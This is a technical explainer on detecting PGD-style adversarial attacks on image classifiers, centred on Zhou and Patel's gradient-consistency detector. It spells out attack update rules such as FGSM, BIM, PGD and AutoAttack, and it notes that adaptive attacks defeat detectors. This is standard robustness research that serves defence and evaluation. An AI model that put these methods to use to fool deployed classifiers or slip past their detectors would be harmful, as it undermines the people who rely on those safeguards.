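# Detecting projected gradient descent attacks by the consistency of a model's gradients

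## PGD attacks and what a detector has to do

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is one of the most common ways to make such an image when the attacker has a copy of the model. It changes the image in small steps that follow the model's gradients, and after each step it brings the total change back within a fixed limit.

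A detector has to flag attacked images, which is a different problem from classifying them correctly. *On Trace of PGD-Like Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) proposes a detector that runs its own short attack (a probe attack) on every incoming image and measures how consistently the model's gradients keep the same direction. Zhou and Patel conjecture that a model responds more linearly to an image that has already been through a PGD attack, so its gradients should change less.

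Adversarial attacks can also work on printed images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone. A large fraction of the photographs still fooled a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 classes.

### Logits, loss and the gradient of the input

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses them to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. In an example with only three classes, if a picture of a cat gets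 logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The loss is a single number for how wrong the model is. Most attacks use the cross-entropy loss,

L(x, y) = −log p(y),

where x is the image, y its true class and p(y) the probability that the model gives to that class. For the cat it is about 0.41. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. For this the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L(x, y), which has one entry per pixel value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose a little. One backward pass through the network yields all 3,072 entries.

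Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write this gradient out through the logits z:

∇L = −(1 − p(y)) ∇z(y) + Σ p(i) ∇z(i), summed over the wrong classes i.

In the cat example, the weights are −0.335 on the cat logit, +0.245 on dog and +0.090 on ship. Moving along the gradient therefore mainly pushes the cat score down and the dog score up, since the weight on ship is much smaller. The Jacobian is the table of all the ∇z, with one row per class. Zhou and Patel's measure compares its rows rather than loss gradients.

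When the model gives the right answer a probability very close to 1, every weight in the formula's sum is close to zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein reproduced this on a published CIFAR-10 model, where PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction.

### Budgets and update rules

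Without a limit, an attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog. The perturbation budget ε sets that limit, and a norm defines the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and L0 counts the changed pixels. A common choice is L∞ with ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Some papers write this as ε = 8. Budgets under different norms are not directly comparable. For example, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 change of about 1.74.

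The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, moving every pixel by ε in its harmful direction would raise the loss as much as the L∞ limit allows. Small changes to thousands of pixels would then add up to a large change in the output. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

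Real networks are not straight-line functions, so a gradient computed at the original image becomes a worse guide as the image moves away from it. Kurakin and his co-authors therefore applied the step repeatedly, with a small step size α and a fresh gradient each time. This is the basic iterative method (BIM):

x₀ = x,  xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))).

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range. The step size was 1 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack took ten steps when ε was 8.

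In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept this update but started from a random point inside the budget. Most people use "PGD" to mean this version. "Projection" means returning the change to the budget, which is done by clipping under L∞ and by shortening the change to length ε under L2. Under L2, the step also uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of the gradient's sign.

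With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. BIM starts at 100. If the gradient entry for this pixel is +0.003, its sign is +1, so the value moves up by 2 to 102. At the changed image the entry might be only +0.0004, but its sign is the same, so the value moves up by 2 again, to 104. PGD might start the same pixel at 105. Two upward steps take it to 107 and then 109, which is above the limit, so the projection sets it back to 108.

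Because PGD starts from a random point, a detector has no standard noise pattern to look for. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the end points lay far apart, with angles between them close to 90°. Equally good attacks on one image can therefore have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel.

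Later attacks refine the same loop:

- MIM, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced, adds a running total of past gradients to each step, which steadies the direction and helps the finished image fool other models too.
- APGD, from Croce and Hein, removes the hand-picked step size: it halves the step when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far.
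- AutoAttack, also theirs, combines two versions of APGD with FAB, another gradient-based attack, and Square, which needs only the model's outputs.

AutoAttack cut the robust accuracy of 13 published models by more than 10%. According to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), researchers still widely consider it the most reliable benchmark. Zhou and Patel group BIM, PGD, MIM and APGD as "PGD-like" attacks, and include AutoAttack because APGD accounts for most of its success.

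### What the detector receives

All of these attacks produce a sequence of images, but the detector receives only the last one. It has no record of the attacker's steps or step size, no clean original to subtract, and no true label. A given input may not come from an attack at all, since most inputs in ordinary use are clean.

The defender has the model, so it can compute gradients at any point near the input. The detector uses these to create its own gradient trajectory, starting from the input, which is where the attacker stopped if the image was attacked. Gradient consistency is therefore an indirect measurement. Zhou and Patel use the behaviour of this new trajectory to infer whether an attack took place, without recovering the attacker's path. Computing the trajectory requires a loss and a label, and the defender has to guess a label that suits the attack.

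Anyone evaluating a detector must also decide whether flagging a failed attack counts as a correct detection. Kurakin and his co-authors point out that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. In Zhou and Patel's tests on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a small image network, still classified 33.5% of the attacked images correctly under BIM with a budget of 2/255. Zhou and Patel want a detector to flag these failed attacks too, sensibly reasoning that a defender should not have to wait for an attack to succeed.

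### Detection rates and false alarms

A detector usually gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that two early detectors could catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by also flagging 40% of clean images, which they considered a failure in itself.

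Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean inputs higher than attacked ones.

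The AUC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, since it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of clean images cares only about the far left of the ROC curve. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) therefore fixes the false positive rate, at 5% for its main figure, and reports the share of attacks that succeed at that setting. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier gives the wrong class that the attacker chose and the detector doesn't flag the image. The success rate can be lower than 100% minus the detection rate, because an attacked image that evades the detector but still gets its correct label lowers the detection rate and does no harm.

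### What the attacker knows

The same detector can look excellent or useless depending on who attacks it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge:

| Attacker | Knows about the detector | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Nothing, not even that it exists | Attacks the classifier alone |
| Limited knowledge | Its type and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data | Trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes the result carries over |
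| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including its parameters | Attacks classifier and detector together |

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and slides by Vassilev for the institute divide knowledge into white-box, gray-box and black-box. A PGD attack is white-box with respect to the classifier because it needs the classifier's gradients, but the label can mislead because the attacker may know nothing about the detector. Zhou and Patel's detection rates for BIM, PGD and the rest are all for attackers who have full access to the classifier and don't try to evade the detector.

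Carlini and Wagner regard that as the weakest test, which any defence should pass easily. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector to fool both the classifier and the detector. Such attacks defeated all ten detectors in their study.

### Why detect at all

The main alternative is adversarial training: training a model on attacked inputs so that it classifies them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, which is cheap, and cut one network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gain does not always extend to stronger attacks. With larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images overfit to them and had no robustness against PGD. They trained on PGD images instead, and stated the aim as a problem with two layers:

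find weights θ that minimise the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all changes within the budget.

PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then lowers the loss at the image PGD finds. With seven PGD steps, each weight update takes eight backward passes instead of one.

The larger drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. With adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Nine years of work have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports 82–94% clean accuracy for robust CIFAR-10 models at the same L∞ budget, and 27–64% under AutoAttack. Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture, though the difference is much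 smaller for L2 budgets.

A detector avoids both drawbacks. It runs alongside a trained model without changing the weights, so the model's predictions on clean images stay the same, except where a false alarm rejects an image. Zhou and Patel fit their detector with 50 clean images and attacked copies of them, so someone who can't retrain the model, such as an outside investigator, could still use it. But a detector needs extra computation for every incoming image, and an alarm does not by itself provide the correct label.

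According to Carlini and Wagner, researchers turned to detection because their attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly kept failing. Carlini and Wagner's results gave little reason to think detection was easier.

The two approaches seem to suit different attacks. Zhou and Patel observe that small perturbations are easy to defend against and hard to detect, while large ones are the reverse. That is a reason to use both, but when they computed their measure on adversarially trained ImageNet models, it could barely separate clean images from attacked ones, because those models' gradients were already steady around clean images.

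## Why an attacked input might show steadier gradients

The detector is based on the idea that PGD attacks work because a network responds almost linearly to small changes in an image. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so gradients computed at several points around an attacked image should agree more closely than gradients computed around a clean one. Apart from the fact about linear functions, this argument is a hypothesis about trained networks, and the measurements support some parts of it much better than others.

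### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

Early explanations blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the opposite property was enough. A linear model computes a class score as w · x, which is the sum of all pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. An FGSM-style step of ε · sign(w) raises the score by

ε · m · n,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. Take ε = 8/255 and, for illustration, m = 0.01. The score of a CIFAR-10 image (n = 3,072) then rises by 0.96, and the score of an ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels (n = 150,528) rises by 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If every weight has size 0.01, noise typically changes the CIFAR-10 score by about 0.02.

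Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose units that behave linearly over much of their range because this makes training easier. They supported their argument partly by comparing models. Logistic regression, which is linear up to its final squashing function, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s before an FGSM attack and 99% after it. Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond only near stored centres, misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but their average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. For a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, the average was 97.6%.

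They also moved one digit along the FGSM direction and plotted the ten logits of a maxout network. The curves were visibly made of straight segments, and the wrong predictions held over a wide range of ε. This is suggestive, but it is only one digit, and the plot shows only how each logit changes along one line. The slope along that line is the dot product of the logit's gradient with the line's direction, so the gradient can turn a long way in the other 783 dimensions of the image without changing the slope.

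### From linear networks to attacked images

The linear explanation is about networks near ordinary images. It shows why a single gradient, computed at the clean image, can predict what happens a distance ε away. It does not imply that a network is more linear around an attacked image than around a clean one. If the explanation held exactly, gradients would be steady around both images, and the detector would have no difference to measure.

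The missing contrast comes from the conjecture that Zhou and Patel add about attacked images. They write the network's response with a first-order Taylor expansion. For an input x̃, a small further change δ and the logit fₙ of class n,

fₙ(x̃ + δ) ≈ fₙ(x̃) + δ · ∇fₙ(x̃).

If a linear approximation of fₙ holds closely throughout a neighbourhood, the gradient ∇fₙ must be nearly the same at every point in it. Around a clean image, both the approximation and the agreement between gradients are expected to fail.

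An attacked image could show steadier gradients if the attack's repeated steps move it from a region where the network is highly nonlinear to one where it is less so. When the detector runs its own probe attack on a clean image, the probe starts in the more nonlinear region. On an attacked image, the probe continues from where the attacker stopped, and Zhou and Patel call the resulting steadiness the sequel attack effect. The probe has to be an attack because random noise did not give them a stable pattern of change.

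This version of the hypothesis is narrower than "attacked images are linear", and easier to believe. An attacked image has steadier gradients than a clean one only at the start of the probe. The difference disappears if the probe runs long enough, since the average cosine approaches 1 as Zhou and Patel add steps.

Attack results support the claim about clean images. If the loss were linear, PGD would gain nothing over FGSM. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The network still classified 43% of the FGSM images correctly, but none of the PGD images. The gradient must therefore have changed enough along PGD's path for the extra steps to help.

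### What the cosine measures

Zhou and Patel compare gradients by their cosine similarity,

cos(g, g′) = g · g′ / (|g| |g′|),

which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the gradient is g at one probe point and g + d at the next, with d perpendicular to g. The dot product of the two gradients is then |g|², and the length of the second is √(|g|² + |d|²), so

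cos = 1 / √(1 + |d|²/|g|²).

With |g| = 1 and |d| = 0.5, the cosine is 0.894. If |g| is 2 and d stays the same, the cosine rises to 0.970. The function is steeper but just as curved, because the gradient still changes by the same amount over the same distance. With |g| = 0.1 and the same d, the cosine is only 0.196, so a nearly flat function with slight ripples can look very inconsistent.

A function's gradients can have a cosine of 1 even when the function isn't linear, because the cosine compares only their directions. For example, exp(w · x) curves upward everywhere, but its gradient is always a positive multiple of w, so any two of its gradients have a cosine of exactly 1. When the cosine is higher around attacked images, the network may be less curved there, or its gradients may be longer, so that the same curvature turns them less.

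One serious possibility is that attacked inputs have longer gradients. An attack that changes a logit a lot within a small budget must pass through places where that logit is steep, because the average slope along the path equals the change divided by the distance. The detector starts at the end of the path, which need not be steep, though there is some reason to expect it to be if the attack keeps climbing.

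Gradient consistency also depends on which function is differentiated. Zhou and Patel use the gradients of the logits, while most other researchers in this area use the gradient of the loss. The loss is curved even if every logit is linear, so its gradient can change while the logit gradients stay constant. In the cat example, suppose the three logit gradients are constant, perpendicular and of length 1. An attack then moves the logits for cat, dog and ship from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0. This changes the weight of the cat gradient in the loss gradient from −0.335 to −0.755, and the weight of the dog gradient from 0.245 to 0.665. The loss gradient becomes 2.4 times as long and turns slightly, with a cosine of 0.988 to the old one.

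### Linear in pieces

Most ResNet-family image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. When the input moves far enough to switch a unit, it enters another linear piece, usually with a different gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each piece their algorithm finds along a line, so a logit's gradient can change only where the input crosses from one piece to another.

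Their toy example is a network that takes a person's age and income, in thousands of dollars, and computes a loan-approval score and a premium:

score = max(0, −1.7 · age + 1.0 · income + 3)

premium = max(0, 2.0 · age − 1.3 · income + 3)

An applicant's income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30. The score stays at 0 until the applicant is 23 years and four months old, then rises linearly to 2. When it starts to rise, its gradient with respect to age and income jumps from (0, 0) to (−1.7, 1.0) and stays there. The premium falls from 4 at age 20 to 0 at 26 years and eight months, when its gradient jumps from (2.0, −1.3) to (0, 0). The ten years therefore contain three linear pieces, and each output's gradient is constant within a piece.

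Image networks have far more pieces. On the straight line from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted an average of 2,583 pieces in their smallest convolutional network and 14,065 in their largest. The count alone does not measure how much the gradient turns, because crossing from one piece to the next may switch a unit that barely affects the output.

Any ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any input, clean or attacked, so "local linearity" is only a useful term if a distance is specified. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) follows earlier theoretical work in separating three scales. At the microscopic scale, no unit switches on or off, so the network is linear. At the macroscopic scale, it is highly non-linear. The mesoscopic scale lies in between, at the typical distance from an image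 to its nearest adversarial example, and linearity is an open question only at this scale. Zhou and Patel's probe works at the mesoscopic scale, with steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255. They also tested a Swin Transformer, an image model with smooth activation functions. Its gradients change gradually instead of jumping, but describing it as locally linear still requires specifying a distance.

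### Measurements between the clean image and the attacked one

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the linear explanation in its strictest form, in which an image and its adversarial version lie on the same linear piece. They drew a straight line from a test image to an FGSM version that the network misclassified, counted the pieces per unit of distance, and did the same for a random change of equal size. The FGSM line crossed many pieces, and usually more than the random line did. In one comparison, using an ordinarily trained network, the median ratio of the first count to the second was 1.36. The lower quartile was 0.99, so the FGSM line crossed fewer pieces in about a quarter of cases. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in unusually non-linear directions.

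They recognised that the explanation doesn't require a single shared piece, since many pieces with nearly the same slope would be enough. So they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in the pieces along the line, and found an average error of more than 250%. This contradicts the claim that one gradient describes the network well all the way to the adversarial example.

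The 250% error does not determine the cosine, however. A gradient that keeps its direction but becomes 3.5 times as long differs from the original by 250%, and its cosine with the original is still 1. Some of the error may come from such a change in length, because the loss gradient that FGSM uses gets longer as the network's confidence falls, as in the cat example.

Gomes's measurements get closer to the quantity that Zhou and Patel use. His aim was to detect networks whose gradients mislead attackers, and his preprint still has drafting notes in it, so the figures deserve some caution. He compared three properties of CIFAR-10 networks:

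| Network | Error of a linear prediction of the logit, relative to its true value (budget 8/255) | Cosine between PGD perturbations on consecutive iterations | Cosine between gradients at the clean image and at the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training for 20 epochs | 5.35 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training for 100 epochs | 3.85 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Network trained on PGD images (budget 8/255) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.85 |

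For the last column, Gomes used DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point where the predicted class changes. He computed the gradient of the difference between the two competing logits at that point and at the clean image. In the network with 100 epochs of ordinary training, the average cosine between these two gradients was 0.34, which corresponds to a turn of about 70° before the image leaves its class.

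This counts against Goodfellow's explanation but not against the detector, which relies on gradients being unsteady around clean images. The PGD column casts doubt on Zhou and Patel's explanation but doesn't refute it. If repeated steps moved an image into increasingly linear regions, one would expect consecutive perturbations to line up at some stage, but their average cosine for the fully trained ResNet-18 is almost zero. However, an average over all iterations could hide agreement near the end. PGD also follows the loss rather than a single logit, and the projection alters its steps once they reach the edge of the perturbation budget.

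Melamed and colleagues reached a more favourable view of linearity, on networks built to resist attacks. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps to the edge of the budget, once in a random direction and once along the gradient, and measured how much the network's gradient changed relative to its original length:

α = |∇N(x + v) − ∇N(x)| / |∇N(x)|.

A small α guarantees a high cosine. If α is below 1, the cosine is at least √(1 − α²), so α = 0.5 means a cosine of at least 0.866. A high cosine does not guarantee a small α, because a gradient can grow without turning. In the robust networks, α was very small in random directions and larger in the adversarial direction, where small deviations add up over the steps. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's ordinary networks, the gradient also changed more in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

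Melamed and colleagues still call the networks "almost linear", partly because the average α was about the same on ImageNet as on CIFAR-100, although ImageNet inputs have almost 50 times as many dimensions. They also proved a version of the claim for two-layer networks with smooth activation functions, trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace. In these networks, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace changes little, relative to its length, over mesoscopic distances. The proof does not cover deep ReLU networks.

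Their attack indirectly supports this. It ranks the possible wrong classes by the gap between two logits divided by the length of the difference between their gradients, a formula that is exact for linear models. Using only gradients from the clean image, this ranking picked target classes well enough for the attack to match all of AutoAttack's successes on ImageNet in about a fifth of the time. Gradients at a clean image evidently contain useful information about points further away, at least in robust networks.

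### How training changes linearity

A network's training can affect its linearity a great deal, which complicates any comparison between clean and attacked images. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, defined a local linearity measure as the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss ℓ makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ · ∇ℓ(x)|, over all changes δ within ε.

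When copies of one architecture were trained on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255, γ, the error in a linear approximation of the loss, depended on the number of PGD steps in the training attack. During training, γ on the training images was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 is enormous for cross-entropy loss, which only reaches 10 when the network gives the right class a probability of about 0.00005. Networks trained against weak attacks had learned a loss surface so irregular that those attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

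It may seem odd that more linear networks are more robust, given that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for the problem. Qin and colleagues' bound explains how both can be true:

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

If γ is small, the gradient term determines how much damage an attack can do, so a linear network is safe only if its gradient is short. Linearity around an image is therefore not in itself a sign of attack, and in adversarially trained networks clean images already have it. γ also describes the loss around clean images, so we cannot use it to tell whether logit gradients are steadier around attacked ones.

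The cosine between the clean image and the boundary differs even between Gomes's two ordinary ResNet-18 models, which he trained for different lengths of time. It is 0.78 for one and 0.34 for the other. A cosine that would be suspiciously high for one model could be normal for the other, so a defender has to learn what is normal for each model.

### Around the attacked image itself

All of these measurements start from clean images. Testing the hypothesis behind the detector requires comparing the surroundings of clean and attacked images, and among the works discussed here only Zhou and Patel's does so. They ran 48 probe steps from clean images and saw the cosines between neighbouring probe points rise gradually, on ResNet-18, ResNet-152 and the Swin Transformer. When they started from images that BIM had already attacked, the cosines were higher from the first steps, and the gap widened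 as the attacker's budget grew from 0 to 16/255. This increase with budget is good evidence that the effect is real, because an accident of image selection would be unlikely to follow the size of the attack so closely.

The size of the contrast varies with the model. In Zhou and Patel's tests, ResNet-18 responded fairly linearly to clean images, while the two larger ImageNet models did not. This seems to conflict with Gomes's results for a ResNet-18 on the same dataset, but a difference in measurement could explain it. Zhou and Patel keep only the class whose gradients agree best, whereas Gomes had to use the two classes on either side of the decision boundary.

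The effect is better established than its explanation. Zhou and Patel interpret the higher cosines around attacked images as greater linearity, but longer logit gradients there would also raise the cosines without any change in curvature. Recording each gradient's length as well as its direction would distinguish between these explanations.

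## Computing the gradient-consistency feature, and what it costs

Zhou and Patel reduce every incoming image to two numbers. They run a six-step probe attack from the image, compute the Jacobian at each of the seven points it visits (including the start), and measure the cosines between the gradients. They then fit a simple curve to the cosines and pass its two parameters to a small classifier, which flags suspected attacks. The method is slow because it computes seven Jacobians per image, although the arithmetic is simple.

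### A label for the probe

The probe uses BIM, which needs a label, but the true label isn't available to the detector. Zhou and Patel use the model's least likely class instead, because they had observed that PGD-like attacks tend to make the true class the least likely one.

Croce and Hein's formula for the loss gradient helps explain why this works. In the cat example, the attack pushes the cat logit down and the dog logit up. Suppose it ends with logits of −1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. Cat is now the least likely class, and with cat as the label, the weights in the loss gradient are −0.983 on the cat logit, +0.936 on dog and +0.047 on ship. These weights have the same signs as the attacker's weights at the start, so the probe continues in the direction of the attack.

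On the clean picture, the least likely class is ship. The weights are then −0.910 on ship, +0.665 on cat and +0.245 on dog, so the probe pushes ship down and mostly raises cat, the correct class. Zhou and Patel describe the probe as "restarting" an attack when the image is clean, but in this example it moves in a direction that no earlier attack has followed and doesn't push towards a misclassification.

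Using the most likely class would have the opposite effect on an attacked image. For the attacked cat, that class is dog, so the probe would push dog down again and partly undo the attack. When Zhou and Patel compared labels on CIFAR-10, the most likely class gave the weakest difference between clean and attacked images. The difference was moderate for a random class and distinct for the least likely class, and it was largest when the least likely class was also the true class. Using the least likely class also avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop an ordinary attack, because its probability is close to zero and its logit therefore keeps a weight close to −1.

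The guess is not equally good on every model. After an alarm, Zhou and Patel replace the model's answer with the least likely class, and the accuracy of these corrections indicates how often the guess is right. With an attack budget of 16/255:

- On ResNet-18 under BIM, the detector flagged 79.2% of the images, and the correction raised accuracy from 0% to 62.4%. The guess was therefore right for about four in five flagged images.
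- On the Swin Transformer under PGD, the detector flagged 98.4% and the correction raised accuracy from 0% to 98.4%, so the guess was right essentially every time.
- On ResNet-152 under BIM, the detector flagged 91.6%, but accuracy after correction was only 0.4%.

The probe can evidently work with a wrong label. Zhou and Patel say the least likely class on ResNet-152 is merely "relevant" to the true class, which is rather vague.

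The choice also assumes the attacker wanted a wrong answer and didn't care which. A targeted attack raises the model's score for one chosen class, and Zhou and Patel report that the probe must then lower the loss of the most likely class to work about as well. Covering both kinds of attack would presumably require two probes, roughly doubling the computation.

### Six steps from the incoming image

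The probe applies the BIM update to the incoming image, with the least likely class as the label. It takes six steps of 2/255 and keeps every pixel value within 8/255 of the incoming image. Zhou and Patel call the resulting points exploitation vectors. The first, x₀, is the incoming image itself, and the last is x₆.

The limit has to be centred on the incoming image because the detector has no clean original. In the earlier example, PGD raised a pixel value from 100 to 108, the most the attack allowed. The probe may now raise it by up to another 8 brightness steps, to 116, which is 16 steps from the original.

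Picking nearby points with random noise would take less computation, since it needs no gradients, but noise probes gave no sequel attack effect in Zhou and Patel's tests on CIFAR-10. This may be partly because of how the points are spaced. If each point is the incoming image plus fresh noise of a fixed size, all the points are about equally far from one another, so there is no reason for some pairs of gradients to agree much more than others. BIM's points lie along a path, where neighbours are close together and points several steps apart are usually further away. BIM also moves in directions that strongly affect the logits. Sotoudeh and Thakur, and later Melamed and colleagues, found that gradients change more along adversarial directions than along random ones, so noise probes have less change to measure.

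The choice of T = 6 steps is less well justified. Zhou and Patel chose it to make the changes within the cosine matrix easy to see, and they warn that it may not give the best detection. Using many more steps would probably be worse, because the difference between clean and attacked images shrinks as T grows.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that an attack moves the image six steps along the path that the probe would have taken from the clean image. A 48-step probe from the clean image covers points 0 to 48 on this path, and one from the attacked image covers points 6 to 54. The two probes share 43 of their 49 points, so most of their cosines are identical. Two six-step probes would share only point 6.

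The clipping may also push the cosines of a long probe towards 1. If the gradient for one pixel keeps its sign, the pixel reaches the limit after four steps of 2/255 and stays there. In the example, its values are 108, 110, 112, 114, 116, 116 and 116. When many pixels have reached the limit, the last few probe points are close together, which is partly why their gradients agree. Clipping cannot explain why attacked images have higher cosines from the first steps, because no pixel has reached the probe's own limit by then.

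### Seven Jacobians and one matrix

At each of the seven probe points, the detector computes the gradient of every logit. For each class n it then fills a 7 × 7 table of cosines,

sₙ(i, j) = cos(∇fₙ(xᵢ), ∇fₙ(xⱼ)), for i, j = 0, 1, …, 6.

The seven cells on the diagonal are always 1 because they compare a gradient with itself. The table is also symmetric, so it holds only 21 different comparisons. A CIFAR-10 model produces ten such tables for each image, and an ImageNet model produces 1,000.

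Zhou and Patel keep only the table with the highest mean, which they call the Adversarial Response Characteristics (ARC) matrix. They reason that an attack need not make the model linear in every logit, so an average over all classes could hide the effect in the classes where it occurs. But the highest of many values tends to be high even when nothing unusual has happened. A clean ImageNet image has 1,000 chances to include one class with fairly steady gradients, compared with ten for a CIFAR-10 image. This is another reason for a defender to learn what is normal for each model separately.

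The cosines in the ARC matrix tend to fall with distance from the diagonal. Zhou and Patel therefore fit the function

A · exp(−|i − j| / σ)

to all 49 cells. They use the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard method for fitting curves by least squares. The two fitted numbers (A, σ) are the ARC vector. The parameter σ measures how slowly the agreement between gradients fades as the probe points get further apart. If A is 1 and σ is 5, the fitted cosine is 0.82 for neighbouring points and 0.30 for points six steps apart.

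A is harder to interpret. Since the diagonal cells are always 1, A would also be 1 if the cosines decayed exactly exponentially. A value above 1 usually means the cosines fall slowly near the diagonal and faster away from it. According to Zhou and Patel, attacked images have a larger σ and a smaller A than clean ones.

Reducing 49 cells to two numbers makes the result easy to plot, and a classifier can learn from it with very few examples. But it discards information. The fitted function depends only on |i − j|, so it has the same value for the first pair of neighbouring points as for the last. If the order of the seven gradients were reversed, A and σ would not change. The gradual rise in the cosines along the diagonal, a conspicuous part of the pattern, therefore affects the ARC vector only through averages. Zhou and Patel chose the two-number summary for simplicity. A classifier that used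 all 21 cosines might detect more, though it would probably need more training images.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Consider an image with only two pixel values, so that every gradient has two entries. A probe with T = 2 visits three points. Suppose that, for one class, the gradients at these points are

(1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8).

Each gradient has length 1, so the cosine of two gradients is their dot product. The first and second give 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80. The first and third give 0.60, and the second and third give 0.96. The full 3 × 3 matrix of cosines, which has ones on the diagonal and counts each pair twice, has a mean of 0.86.

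Suppose a second class has gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Their pairwise cosines are 0, −1 and 0, and the mean of the full table, including the 1s on the diagonal, is only 0.11. The detector therefore keeps the first class. Fitting the exponential function to the nine cells of the first class's table by least squares gives A ≈ 1.03 and σ ≈ 4.6.

Now let the probe start one step further along the same path, as if an earlier attack had already taken the first step. The gradients are

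(0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.866),

and the cosines are 0.96 for the first pair, 0.92 for the outer pair and 0.99 for the last pair. The mean of the table rises to 0.97. The fit gives A ≈ 1.01 and σ ≈ 25.

| Steps between the points | Cosines, original start | Fitted value | Cosines, later start | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.03 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 and 0.99 | 0.97 |
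| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

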